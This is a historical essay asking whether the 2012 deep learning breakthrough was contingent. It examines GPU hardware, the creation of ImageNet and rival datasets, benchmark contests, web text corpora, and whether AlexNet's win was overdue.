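Others were reaching similar conclusions. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford published a paper on training deep networks with GPUs. ACM SIGGRAPH's *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025) reports that teams at Stanford and New York University had by then cut experiments from weeks to days. A course report from Toronto, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, cites LeCun as saying that students in Irvine, California, claimed a 100-fold speed-up. The groups were not isolated from one another, but so many attempts in so short a time suggest that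 GPU training was an easy idea to have once the cards were fast and convenient.

Early GPU programs were still awkward to use. Ciresan, Meier and colleagues (2011) complained that previous GPU versions of convolutional networks were tied to the constraints of the hardware, and wrote a more flexible one. They wanted to try many designs, because researchers mostly chose the parts of a network by trial and error. Faster chips helped with testing designs as much as with training any single large network.

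### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gives the best-known argument that luck decided the matter. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. For decades, she argues, researchers had little influence over hardware. General-purpose chips improved so fast that the next ordinary processor might overtake a specialised machine. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so machine learning researchers sensibly worked around the hardware they had.

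Hooker's main example is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, yet the field took more than two decades to accept them. She blames this largely on CPUs, which have to pass data through a narrow channel to and from memory and so are poor at multiplying matrices. Projects to build special hardware for neural networks failed for lack of customers and shared software. In what she calls a "hardware fluke", researchers then found a new use for chips that the games industry had already paid for.

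Software also held back neural networks. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules. They made symbolic AI easy to write and neural networks cumbersome. Good tools for neural networks began to appear only around 2002.

Hooker compares two systems that learned to recognise cats. The one Google described in 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Thousands of cores spend much of their time exchanging data, and the later group could learn from the earlier one, so the comparison doesn't show that one GPU equals 4,000 cores. It does show how much cheaper such work became, but also that a rich company could train a very large network without GPUs.

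The history supports Hooker's claim that hardware affects when an idea succeeds better than it supports her stronger claim that hardware can let an inferior idea beat a better one. Her main example is a good idea that lost for a long time because the hardware didn't suit it, then won when the hardware improved. To support the stronger claim, she would need a better method that lost only because it lacked the right chip. Her nearest candidate is the capsule network, an unusual design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. Nobody has shown that it would have beaten ordinary networks on better-suited hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

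ACM SIGARCH, the professional association for computer architects, published a discussion of her argument that gives the obvious reply that deep learning won fairly, by getting better results as hardware became more powerful. The discussion also explains that this reply is incomplete because researchers choose methods that run well on the chips they have, and companies then design chips for those methods. A good alternative could go unnoticed because nobody can afford to build the hardware needed to show how well it works.

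### Neural computers before GPUs

But such machines have existed. The Chip Letter's *ILLIAC IV Supercomputer* describes a design from the 1960s with 64 processors that all performed the same instruction on different data. In the 1980s Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*. Hooker lists it among the machines that favoured logic programming and were therefore poorly suited to neural networks. But its designer, Danny Hillis, says in an oral history published by the Computer History Museum (2024) that he wanted a machine to simulate connected networks of neurons and chose the name for that reason, though he also had in mind "semantic networks", which represent knowledge as links between concepts.

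The Connection Machine's processors also handled only a single bit at a time, so the company had to add a separate chip for decimal arithmetic to every group of 32. Thelen records that the company later gave up on custom processors because ordinary ones were gaining speed more quickly. The company went bankrupt in 1994. Intel also made a neural network chip, decades before Google began its own in 2013. The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* reprints a magazine column that credits Intel's chip with the theoretical intelligence of a cockroach and quotes someone saying that nobody at Intel knew what to make of it.

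Several companies built parallel hardware for neural networks but couldn't sell enough machines to keep up with ordinary processors. Their failures count against one version of the luck story, in which neural networks had to wait because nobody thought of such hardware. Games solved the sales problem by providing millions of customers who would replace their graphics cards every few years. By 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues could buy a high-end card for $200 to $500, with no risk that its maker would abandon the product line.

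### Would someone have built a similar chip anyway?

Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, disputes Hooker's picture in an essay that he warns overstates his view for effect. He argues that brains and deep learning systems use the same basic principles: large, flexible networks that learn mostly by predicting their input. They look different because they run on different hardware. A brain has only about 10 to 20 watts of power, so it uses sparse connections and slow signals. A GPU has far more power but works efficiently only on large, full tables of numbers, so engineers use big, dense networks even where many weights are unnecessary. On this view, successful methods are versions of the same principles adapted to the available machine, and physical limits also shape the machine.

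Millidge's argument makes it less likely that neural networks won by chance, but it is weaker as an account of history. Neural networks resemble brains partly because early researchers were copying brains, and a principle can be correct for centuries before anyone has a chip that can exploit it. He also accepts that chips designed more like the brain would allow another approach, which engineers have barely explored. So on his account, luck could still have had a large part in the particular form AI took, including how much electricity and data it needs.

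He also doubts that GPUs are such a good match. In a single pass through a network, each weight takes part in only a few operations, and moving it from memory takes far more time and energy than the arithmetic. Large batches of examples reduce this problem by letting the chip use each weight many times once it is loaded. So the match was good enough, and researchers could improve it by changing how they trained networks.

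Engineers had strong reasons to build parallel chips regardless of AI. In *The Future of GPU Computing*, Dally (2009) argued that processors doing one thing at a time were no longer getting faster at the old rate, so further gains would have to come from doing many things at once. As Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally had a commercial interest in GPUs, but makers of other chips were moving in the same direction. Fatahalian and Houston (2008), in *A Closer Look at GPUs*, placed GPUs alongside Sun's UltraSPARC and the Cell, a chip from Sony, Toshiba and IBM. However, the Cell also depended on gaming, because Sony wanted it for the PlayStation 3, so a world without demanding video games would have had neither the Cell nor the GPU.

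People also tend to find new uses for cheap parallel chips. After scientists took up GPUs, Nvidia added features for scientific work, such as more precise arithmetic. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) describes how the same chips became important for mining cryptocurrencies, another use their designers had not planned. Neural networks were therefore one of several calculations that people moved onto GPUs because the chips were cheap and fast. People could not have predicted in 2000 which of these would matter most, but it was quite likely that somebody would try neural networks.

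### How long a delay without GPUs?

Suppose that graphics chips had never become programmable, and that everything else had stayed the same. If the computing power that a given sum buys in CPUs doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. To make up for losing a speed-up of S, researchers would have to wait until 2^(t/T) = S, which gives

years lost = T × log₂(S).

A speed-up of 10 to 20 times and a doubling time of 1.5 to 2 years imply a delay of about 5 to 8.6 years on a single machine. This estimate is illustrative, and both inputs are open to question.

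| Speed-up from GPU | Doubling every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 20 | 6.5 years | 8.6 years | 13.0 years |
| 100 | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |

The first row uses the Microsoft result of 2005 after allowing for Intel's library, and the last takes Scherer and Behnke's comparison at face value. For the cards of 2009, the corrected factor of 8 to 13 fits the lower part of the 10-to-20 range. The doubling time looks optimistic. Hooker says that microprocessor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, which is ten doublings, or one every three years. Falling prices would shorten the doubling time for computing power per dollar, but the slowdown in ordinary processors that Dally warned about would lengthen it. Six to ten years is therefore a reasonable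 range for someone with one computer and no GPU.

Few serious researchers would have kept using one computer for that long. If n machines share the work at efficiency e, the delay falls to T × log₂(S/(n × e)), where T is the doubling time and S is the speed-up from graphics chips. Eight machines at 50 percent efficiency do the work of four, so a speed-up of 10 to 20 shrinks to 2.5 to 5. At a doubling time of two years, that gap takes 2.6 to 4.6 years to close. A laboratory like Hinton's could easily have bought eight computers, though programming them to train one network together would have been harder.

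The formula leaves out the effect of slower experiments on researchers. If each trial takes weeks instead of days, people test fewer ideas and learn less, and some give up. But researchers might also have put more effort into methods that needed less computation. Special chips for neural networks would probably have taken the place of GPUs eventually. Google began developing one in 2013, after deep learning had proved useful, but a company would have been much less willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on such a chip before then. My guess is that without programmable GPUs, the breakthrough would have come three to six years later for university laboratories, with a shorter delay for a company with large data centres.

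By the same arithmetic, the wrong kind of chip can explain only part of deep learning's delay. If GPU-like hardware had been available throughout, at 10 to 20 times the speed of the CPUs of the day, researchers would have reached the computing power of 2012 between 2003 and 2007. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation date from 1989, so at least 14 of the 23 years from then to 2012 have some other explanation, such as the slow growth of computing in general or the lack of data.

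GPUs also affected who could take part. They let two students and their supervisor train AlexNet on a pair of gaming cards. Without GPUs, the first convincing result would more likely have come from a company such as Google, which could already train one network on 16,000 cores and would have had less reason to publish its methods.

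## Would the large datasets have been built anyway?

Krizhevsky's two gaming cards would have been of little use without enough images to train on. A network of AlexNet's size can simply memorise a few thousand examples, and few reliably labelled image datasets of the mid-2000s had many more than that. ImageNet supplied enough labelled images, although Fei-Fei Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she started it.

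### How Li's group made ImageNet

Li had checked about 9,000 pictures herself for an earlier dataset, Caltech 101. When she arrived at Princeton in 2007, she wanted to cover every kind of object that people commonly encounter. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had put that number at roughly 30,000. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that the most popular dataset of the time covered 20 kinds.

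Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English begun by the Princeton psychologist George Miller. It groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific, so "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". Christiane Fellbaum, who had worked on WordNet for 20 years, became Li's neighbour in 2007, according to Princeton Engineering. Li dropped verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 kinds of object.

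Her group typed the names into image search engines, along with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and collected over 10,000 candidate pictures per category. Only about one search result in ten was correct, so people had to check them. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, give the sum that showed how long this would take:

40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 checkers ÷ 2 pictures a second = 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

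That is 19 years of nonstop work for one person, or 83 years at eight hours a day and 250 days a year. At $10 an hour, it would cost about $1.7 million. A large company could easily have paid this, but Li could not, and all her applications for federal grants for the project failed.

The group considered letting algorithms choose the pictures, but rejected the idea because the dataset could then be no better than the algorithms. Then Li heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010 about 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked pictures for ImageNet.

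Each worker saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the ones that showed the object. For every category, at least ten people judged a first sample, and the researchers used their votes to calculate how much agreement to require for the rest. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97 percent confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83 percent that it showed a Burmese cat. Independent checkers later found 99.7 percent of a sample correct. However, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that workers could only confirm or reject the label they were given. The 99.7 percent therefore measures whether the named object was in the picture, not whether another category would have fitted better.

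When Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced the dataset in *ImageNet*, it had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and they hoped to reach 50 million pictures within two years. By 2014 it had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. The shortfall made no difference to AlexNet, because the ImageNet contest used only about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A replacement dataset would therefore have needed less than a tenth of ImageNet's eventual number of pictures to train AlexNet.

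### Why more data looked like a waste

In 2007 a mentor warned Li that she was getting too far ahead of her field. Others asked why anyone would attempt thousands of categories when algorithms could not yet recognize one well. In 2009 the main American vision conference accepted her group's work as a poster rather than a talk.

The doubters had a reasonable case. A trained model's error on new pictures has two main parts:

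error = what the model would get wrong even with unlimited data + what it gets wrong because it has seen too few examples.

More data reduces only the second part. In a simple model it soon becomes small, and extra pictures stop helping. In a large network it stays very large until there are a great many pictures, so the network looks like a bad method on a small dataset. Researchers therefore had little reason to collect more data while their models were simple, or to build large models while their datasets were small.

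Later experiments on the object detectors of the period support the doubters. These detectors compared parts of a picture with templates of an object's edges. *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) found that the detectors stopped improving at about 100 examples per template. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015), a car detector trained on all the available data did only 1 percent better than one trained on a third of it. *Are all training examples equally valuable?* (2013) reports that accuracy fell as the last examples were added, though the experimenters had sorted the examples so that the least useful came last.

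None of these results existed in 2007, but they suggest that the doubters understood their own methods well. They mistook a limit of the models for a limit of data. Zhu and colleagues found that templates with shared parts did significantly better using the same description of the image, and they expected the largest gains to come from algorithms that could use large datasets.

Li also had some evidence on her side. Her algorithms had worked better with the larger and more varied Caltech 101. Researchers at MIT had shown that even a crude method, which labels a picture by finding similar ones, gave reasonable results if it had enough pictures to search. But the first two ImageNet contests produced such small gains that Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

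### What could have replaced it

Most of the figures for public datasets below come from Deng and colleagues, Li and Deng, or *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

| Dataset | Date | Pictures | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 2005–2012 | 21,738 in the last edition | 20 categories, checked | Public |
| ESP game | By 2006 | Millions | Words on which two players agreed | 60,000 pictures public |
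| Lotus Hill | 2007 | 50,000, plus 587,000 video frames | Detailed outlines of objects | For sale |
| Tiny Images | 2008 | 80 million, each 32 × 32 pixels | Search terms, unchecked | Public |
| SUN | 2010 | 131,000 | Types of scene | Public |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 1.26 million for training | 1,000 categories, checked | Public |
| Facebook's faces | By 2014 | 4.4 million | Names of about 4,000 people | Private |
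| Google's JFT | By 2015 | 100 million, later 300 million | About 15,000 categories at first | Private |

PASCAL VOC had careful labels but far too few pictures. Its 2012 edition had about 5,700 for training object detectors, or one for every 10,500 weights in a network of AlexNet's size, compared with one for every 50 in the ImageNet contest. Researchers can enlarge a dataset by cropping and flipping its pictures, but a network trained only on PASCAL would probably not have won by a large enough margin to change many minds.

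Tiny Images is a better candidate. Deng and colleagues estimated that 10 to 25 percent of its pictures were clean, which would make 8 to 20 million usable ones, about as many as ImageNet eventually had. Anyone could have paid Mechanical Turk workers to find them. Krizhevsky, in Toronto, had already helped make CIFAR-10, a small version with 60,000 checked pictures in ten categories. But a Tiny Images picture has only 1,024 pixels, compared with about 140,000 for an average ImageNet picture, so success on Tiny Images would have been less convincing evidence that a method worked on real photographs.

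Other researchers were finding the same tools. The MIT group that made Tiny Images used WordNet for its search terms, and in 2008 Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth published a paper on labelling images through Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk, whose arrival Li and Krishna call a "fortunate coincidence", was available to every vision laboratory. But few of them would have spent years on a project that might have produced only a dataset. If Li had dropped the idea in 2007, somebody else would plausibly have published a million labelled photographs one to four years after she did. Two large public datasets, COCO and Places, appeared in 2014, though by then their makers had seen how much AlexNet gained from ImageNet.

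The companies could have moved sooner. Google had licensed the ESP game in 2006 and used it to collect labels from the public. By the mid-2010s, companies could even do without paid labelling. Armand Joulin and colleagues at Facebook trained networks with AlexNet's design on 100 million Flickr photographs, using the words people had written beside them as labels.

A company could have trained a network like AlexNet on a private dataset, but results on that dataset would have done little to persuade outsiders. Google's cat network of 2012 learned from 10 million unlabelled frames of YouTube video, and the researchers reported its accuracy on ImageNet to show that this training was useful. Facebook trained its face recognition system on users' private photographs in 2014 and then tested it on a public set of faces. A company can therefore keep its training data secret and still convince people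 if there is a public test. Without ImageNet, the best-known public test of object recognition would have had 20 categories, and universities that believed Google's results would have had no comparable data to use in building on them.

### A shared test with hidden answers

Li's group could have released the pictures without running a contest. The contest copied PASCAL VOC, which had held one every year since 2005. Entrants received labelled training pictures and unlabelled test pictures, sent in their guesses, and learned their scores when the competition closed. From 2011 on, the organisers did not publish the test labels.

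Secrecy matters because a researcher who can see the answers will keep changes that happen to suit those particular pictures, even without meaning to. The organisers also have to enforce it. In 2015 they barred the Chinese search company Baidu for a year because its team had used extra accounts to test its system far more often than the rules allowed.

The size of the test also made its results hard to dispute. If a system has an error rate of *e* on *n* pictures, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). With an error rate of 15 percent and 100,000 test pictures, that is 0.11 percentage points, while AlexNet won by about eleven points. Without the contest, the evidence for AlexNet would have been its inventors' own report that it worked, as it is for many new methods.

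By then, researchers accepted this kind of result as decisive, though they had not always done so. Koch and Peterson trace the change to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its large AI programme of the 1980s, managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work had sometimes judged it by how other researchers reacted to a talk. In 1985 one manager, Allen Sears, who had a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition instead. Every group would attempt the same task, the group whose program was most accurate on unseen recordings would win the grant, and all the groups would have to share their methods.

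His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first competition in 1987. It compared a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model, of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams taking part, it won easily. Contests then spread to other parts of AI, and eventually a paper usually needed a record score to get into a leading conference.

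Papers in the early years of machine learning often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables that listed only the final accuracy gradually replaced these plots. This change suited neural networks particularly well, because they needed a great deal of data and came with few mathematical guarantees, and neither weakness showed in the tables. If researchers had kept judging methods by how little data they needed, AlexNet's victory would have been easier to dismiss.

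Koch and Peterson base this history on archives and 45 interviews, and add a count of keywords in 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues. By that count, work on neural networks rose sharply from 2013 while work on rival methods stayed roughly flat. But the count starts in 1993, after DARPA's competitions had begun to spread, so it cannot show what the field would have been like without them. That part of the argument depends on the archives and on people's memories, including those of officials who introduced the competitions. It is also unclear whether PASCAL VOC, or the prize Netflix offered in 2006 for better film recommendations, would have existed without DARPA's example. Holding a competition is a simple enough idea that somebody would probably have tried it, though perhaps without the grant money that made researchers take part.

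### Text that nobody had to label

Language models did not need a service like Mechanical Turk to label their training data, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next word in the text. A text of *n* words supplies *n* − 1 labeled examples. Koch and Peterson single out work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google in 2013 for showing how much a network could learn from this kind of prediction, though researchers had built smaller word-predicting networks a decade earlier.

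People had written the text, and often collected it, for other reasons. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded by the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz, has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away so that small groups can work with the kind of data search engines have. BooksCorpus contains about 11,000 free books, many of them duplicates, from a self-publishing website. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT collected it in 2015 for a project that matched books with their film versions. BooksCorpus later helped train OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's 2018 language model, BERT.

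OpenAI built WebText to train GPT-2. Many pages in Common Crawl were junk, so the company took only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Reddit's users had in effect unknowingly done the sorting that Li had to pay for. WebText contained about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words.

All of these collections had replacements. Carnegie Mellon University gathered a billion web pages for research in early 2009, and Google and Microsoft copied much of the web continually for their search engines. Language models would have been short of text only if the web or the laws had been different.

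Copyright law could have prevented the large datasets. A rule against copying web pages without permission was never very likely, because it would also have crippled search engines. A rule that allowed copying for search but not for training is easier to imagine. Under that rule, developers could still have used old books, government documents and Wikipedia, whose licence allows reuse. English Wikipedia supplied 2.5 billion of the 3.3 billion words used to train BERT, so BERT would have lost little. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion word fragments, roughly a hundred times as much, and a model on that scale would have needed licences from many publishers, which would have favoured the richest companies. In practice, American judges did not rule on training chatbots with copyrighted books until 2025, after the industry had been doing it for years.

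Closed platforms would also have changed who could build language models more than whether anyone could. Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023 and sold Google a licence in 2024. If it had done so in 2017, OpenAI would have needed another way to find good pages. By 2020 it had a program that picked out the better parts of Common Crawl. But if most online writing had stayed inside services such as AOL or Facebook, their owners could have trained language models, and a small laboratory like OpenAI would have had to ask them for access.

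A smaller web would have limited language models less than its size suggests, because developers discarded most of the text they collected from it. For GPT-3, OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, or about one part in eighty. If there had been a tenth as much text to choose from, OpenAI could have accepted worse pages or trained on the good ones several times. The resulting model would probably have been somewhat weaker, as language models still tend to be in languages with little text online.

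## Was the 2012 ImageNet result overdue or premature?

The ImageNet contest had offered more than a million labelled pictures since 2010, but nobody entered a deep network until 2012. The result may have been overdue, with the necessary components already available but unused. Or it may have been premature, achieved by an unusually able team well before anyone else could have done it. In that case, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton would have been much harder to replace.

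### The winning entry

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with eight layers of weights. It takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The first five layers are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The network has 650,000 units, and about 95 percent of its 60 million weights are in the fully connected layers. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

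The contest allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error only if all five were wrong. People cite two error rates for AlexNet because the team submitted two versions. ImageNet (2012) lists 16.4 percent for a version trained only on the contest's pictures and 15.3 percent for one also trained on a larger ImageNet release from 2011. Both versions averaged the predictions of several networks, while a single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 percent.

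None of the five rival teams in this part of the contest used a deep network. They described each picture with hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and trained fairly simple classifiers on those measurements. The best three finished within one percentage point of each other, which suggests that this approach was close to its limit.

### When the parts became available

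AlexNet used rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Most earlier networks used a curve called tanh, which flattens for large inputs. On the flat parts, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so learning is slow. In the team's test on CIFAR-10, a small network with rectified units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh units. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken 30 to 36 days.

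Dropout switches off each hidden unit in the large layers with probability one half each time the network sees a training picture, so no unit can rely on particular other units. Data augmentation enlarges a dataset by cropping and flipping its pictures, which gave AlexNet up to 2,048 versions of each one.

Many of the early dates below come from Schmidhuber.

| Part | Earliest version | Version a team could use for photographs |
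|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 |
| Convolution | 1979 | 1989, with backpropagation |
| Rectified units | 1969 | 2010 |
| Data augmentation | By 1998 | 2003 |
| GPU code for convolutional networks | 2006 | Early 2011 |
| Labelled pictures | 2009 | 2010 |
| Dropout | 1990, in a related form | Summer 2012 |

The 2011 date for GPU code refers to the flexible program from Schmidhuber's laboratory. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* also lists less flexible versions from 2006, 2009 and 2010.

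Every component of AlexNet except dropout was available by early 2011, so a similar network without it could have entered that year's contest. Dropout became available only in the summer of 2012, a few months before AlexNet won. Schmidhuber says that rectified units and dropout helped but that a network could win vision contests without them. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that their network overfitted substantially without dropout, meaning that it memorised its training pictures. Both claims can be true, because a team without dropout could have built smaller fully connected layers to limit overfitting. Google's winning network of 2014 had about one-twelfth as many weights as AlexNet.

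AlexNet's margin of victory was also wide enough that a cruder network could have won. Its error rate on the 2010 test images was 17.0 percent. Splitting the network across two graphics cards had lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points, rescaling the units' outputs had lowered it by another 1.2, and overlapping the regions that the network summarises had lowered it by 0.3. If these effects simply add up, a network without any of them would have scored 19.7 percent. No entrant in 2010 or 2011 got below 25 percent, so the network could also have done without dropout and kept its lead if that had added less than about five points.

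### Digits, traffic signs and speech

The best evidence that the result was overdue is that similar networks were already winning elsewhere. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes the digit records that Schmidhuber's group set without pretraining. The group's best network had 12 million weights and no convolutional layers. It misread 0.35 percent of the 10,000 test digits, compared with the previous record of 0.39 percent, which came from a more complicated method. The group rotated, stretched and warped the 60,000 training images afresh on every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

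Training that network took 114.5 hours on one gaming card. The card ran the main calculations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. Cireşan and his co-authors wondered why nobody had published such an experiment before. One reason was that deep networks of this kind seemed to work no better than shallow ones. Another was that nobody wanted to wait months to check, so this mistaken belief went untested.

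By January 2011 the laboratory's GPU program could train large convolutional networks in days instead of months. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used it to set records in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), with error rates of 19.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 percent on NORB, a set of pictures of three-dimensional objects.

Schmidhuber calls this family of networks DanNet, after Dan Cireşan, and counts four contest wins before AlexNet's. The first two were for recognizing Chinese handwriting in May 2011 and traffic signs that August. The two in 2012 were for dividing images into regions and detecting cancer in medical images. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's survey of the field, reports that DanNet had an error rate of 0.56 percent in the traffic sign contest, compared with 1.19 percent for people. The best method without a neural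 network made six times as many errors as DanNet. The closest competitor was another neural network, from Pierre Sermanet and LeCun, so two groups entered such networks in the same vision contest more than a year before AlexNet.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors cite Cireşan and compare their two-GPU design with one of his, so AlexNet was not an independent rediscovery of this work. But his victories had not persuaded the researchers who competed on ImageNet to adopt his approach. CIFAR-10's pictures are tiny and traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise, so a sceptic could still think that photographs of ordinary objects were a different problem.

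Speech recognition was changing at the same time. A typical recogniser cut a recording into very short slices, estimated which speech sound each slice belonged to, and then searched for the most likely words. Mohamed and Dahl's 2009 networks took over the middle step, so a company could adopt one without rebuilding the rest of its system. The two students took the method to Microsoft as interns in 2010. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft reported that a deep network cut word errors in telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. IBM and Google also found improvements on their own recordings, and in 2012 Google began using neural networks for voice search on Android phones.

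Three large companies therefore had reason to hire neural network researchers before anyone saw AlexNet's score. This second route to deep learning also relied on Hinton's students, but it did not depend on his group entering the ImageNet contest.

### Memory, code and a lack of interest

Hardware is the first reason to think AlexNet came early. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by graphics memory and the training time they would tolerate. According to their slides, the network used about 2 gigabytes on each card. Gaming cards from 2009 typically had about 1 gigabyte and were much slower. Cireşan's team found that its program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on the older GTX 285. A full-sized AlexNet in 2009 would have needed perhaps four cards and more complicated code.

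However, AlexNet would probably still have won with less memory, though by a smaller margin. A version on one graphics card, with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, had an error rate only 1.2 percentage points higher. That version kept more than half the weights, so a network truly half the size might have done somewhat worse.

Krizhevsky's programming was also unusual. His code trained on 128 pictures at a time while the ordinary processor prepared the next batch, and the two graphics cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Cireşan's team called optimising such code by hand "very time-consuming and error prone". Few people could write such code in 2012, but Cireşan had already written a fast program of his own. Krizhevsky also published his code. If he had done so without entering the contest, somebody else could have used it.

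I find the lack of interest a stronger argument. In a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so, supposedly, nobody could learn from it how to design a vision system. They call the change that followed AlexNet "overdue". As the winners, they had reason to see it that way, but the other teams' methods support their account of what the field believed. Even Schmidhuber's group, which had suitable code and the same model of graphics card by January 2011, spent the next 20 months on other contests.

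In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern explains why a field might neglect a method that works. Supercomputers could have produced impressive neural networks years earlier if researchers had known the right techniques. But finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would pay to run those attempts on supercomputers. Poor results on small problems also discouraged funders. According to gwern, this lasted until a single GPU was enough to set records. By then, a surplus of unused computing power, known as an overhang, had built up.

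AlexNet's own numbers fit this explanation. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* calculates the cost of training as

Training the 2012 ImageNet network took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The forward pass for one picture used about 10⁹ multiply-adds, each counted as two operations, and the forward and backward passes together took three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. Training went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times.

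An ordinary four-core processor of the time could do at most about 0.2 trillion operations a second, so it would have needed 38 days at full speed to train AlexNet. The GPUs ran at a little over 40 percent of their peak speed, and at that efficiency the processor would have taken about three months. A laboratory could therefore have trained AlexNet without a GPU, but ImageNet entrants had 106 days between the release of the training pictures and the final deadline. That was enough time for one training run on the processor, or about 19 consecutive runs on Krizhevsky's two GPUs.

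### How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technology, tested whether the 2012 result was a sudden break with earlier progress. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The calculation needs only three scores. The winning error rates were 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet's was 16.4 percent without the extra pictures. The size of the jump is

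years ahead of trend = (improvement from 2011 to 2012 ÷ improvement from 2010 to 2011) − 1,

where the 1 stands for the year that passed anyway. With the raw error rate, this is 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1, or about 3 years. But cutting errors from 50 to 49 percent is presumably easier than cutting them from 2 to 1 percent, so AI Impacts also tried two measures that give more weight to improvements at low error rates. The logarithm of the error rate gave 4 years, and one divided by the error rate gave 6.

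These figures are fragile because the trend comes from a single year's improvement. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.0 percent instead of 28.2, the last measure would have put AlexNet about 12 years ahead, over AI Impacts' threshold. The two contests also weren't quite the same test. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, removing some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach".

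A jump also doesn't show whether a result was overdue or premature. A brilliant team working ahead of its time would produce a jump, but so would an ordinary team trying a method that everyone else had ignored. The test does suggest that the older methods, improving at their 2010–2011 rate, would have taken until about 2015 to 2018 to match AlexNet. They may even have stalled, since the 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

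### Old networks with new methods

Rerunning old networks helps separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of limited computing power. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun's group used to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. It had only about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, he notes in *Deep Neural Nets*. He kept the same dataset but added methods from later decades, including dropout and data augmentation, and cut test errors by about 60 percent.

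Better methods could therefore have made neural networks more competitive in the 1990s, when support vector machines were overtaking them, but could not have made a 1989 network recognise a thousand kinds of object. LeCun's group would also have struggled to find these methods, because training took them three days. Karpathy's laptop did it in about 90 seconds, so he could see almost at once whether an idea worked.

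OpenAI's similar comparison for AlexNet, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), reports that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cheaper hardware contributed a further 11-fold saving over the same period. Part of the 44-fold gain arose because the Toronto team trained AlexNet for longer than necessary. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the images instead of 90, the gain would have been 30-fold.

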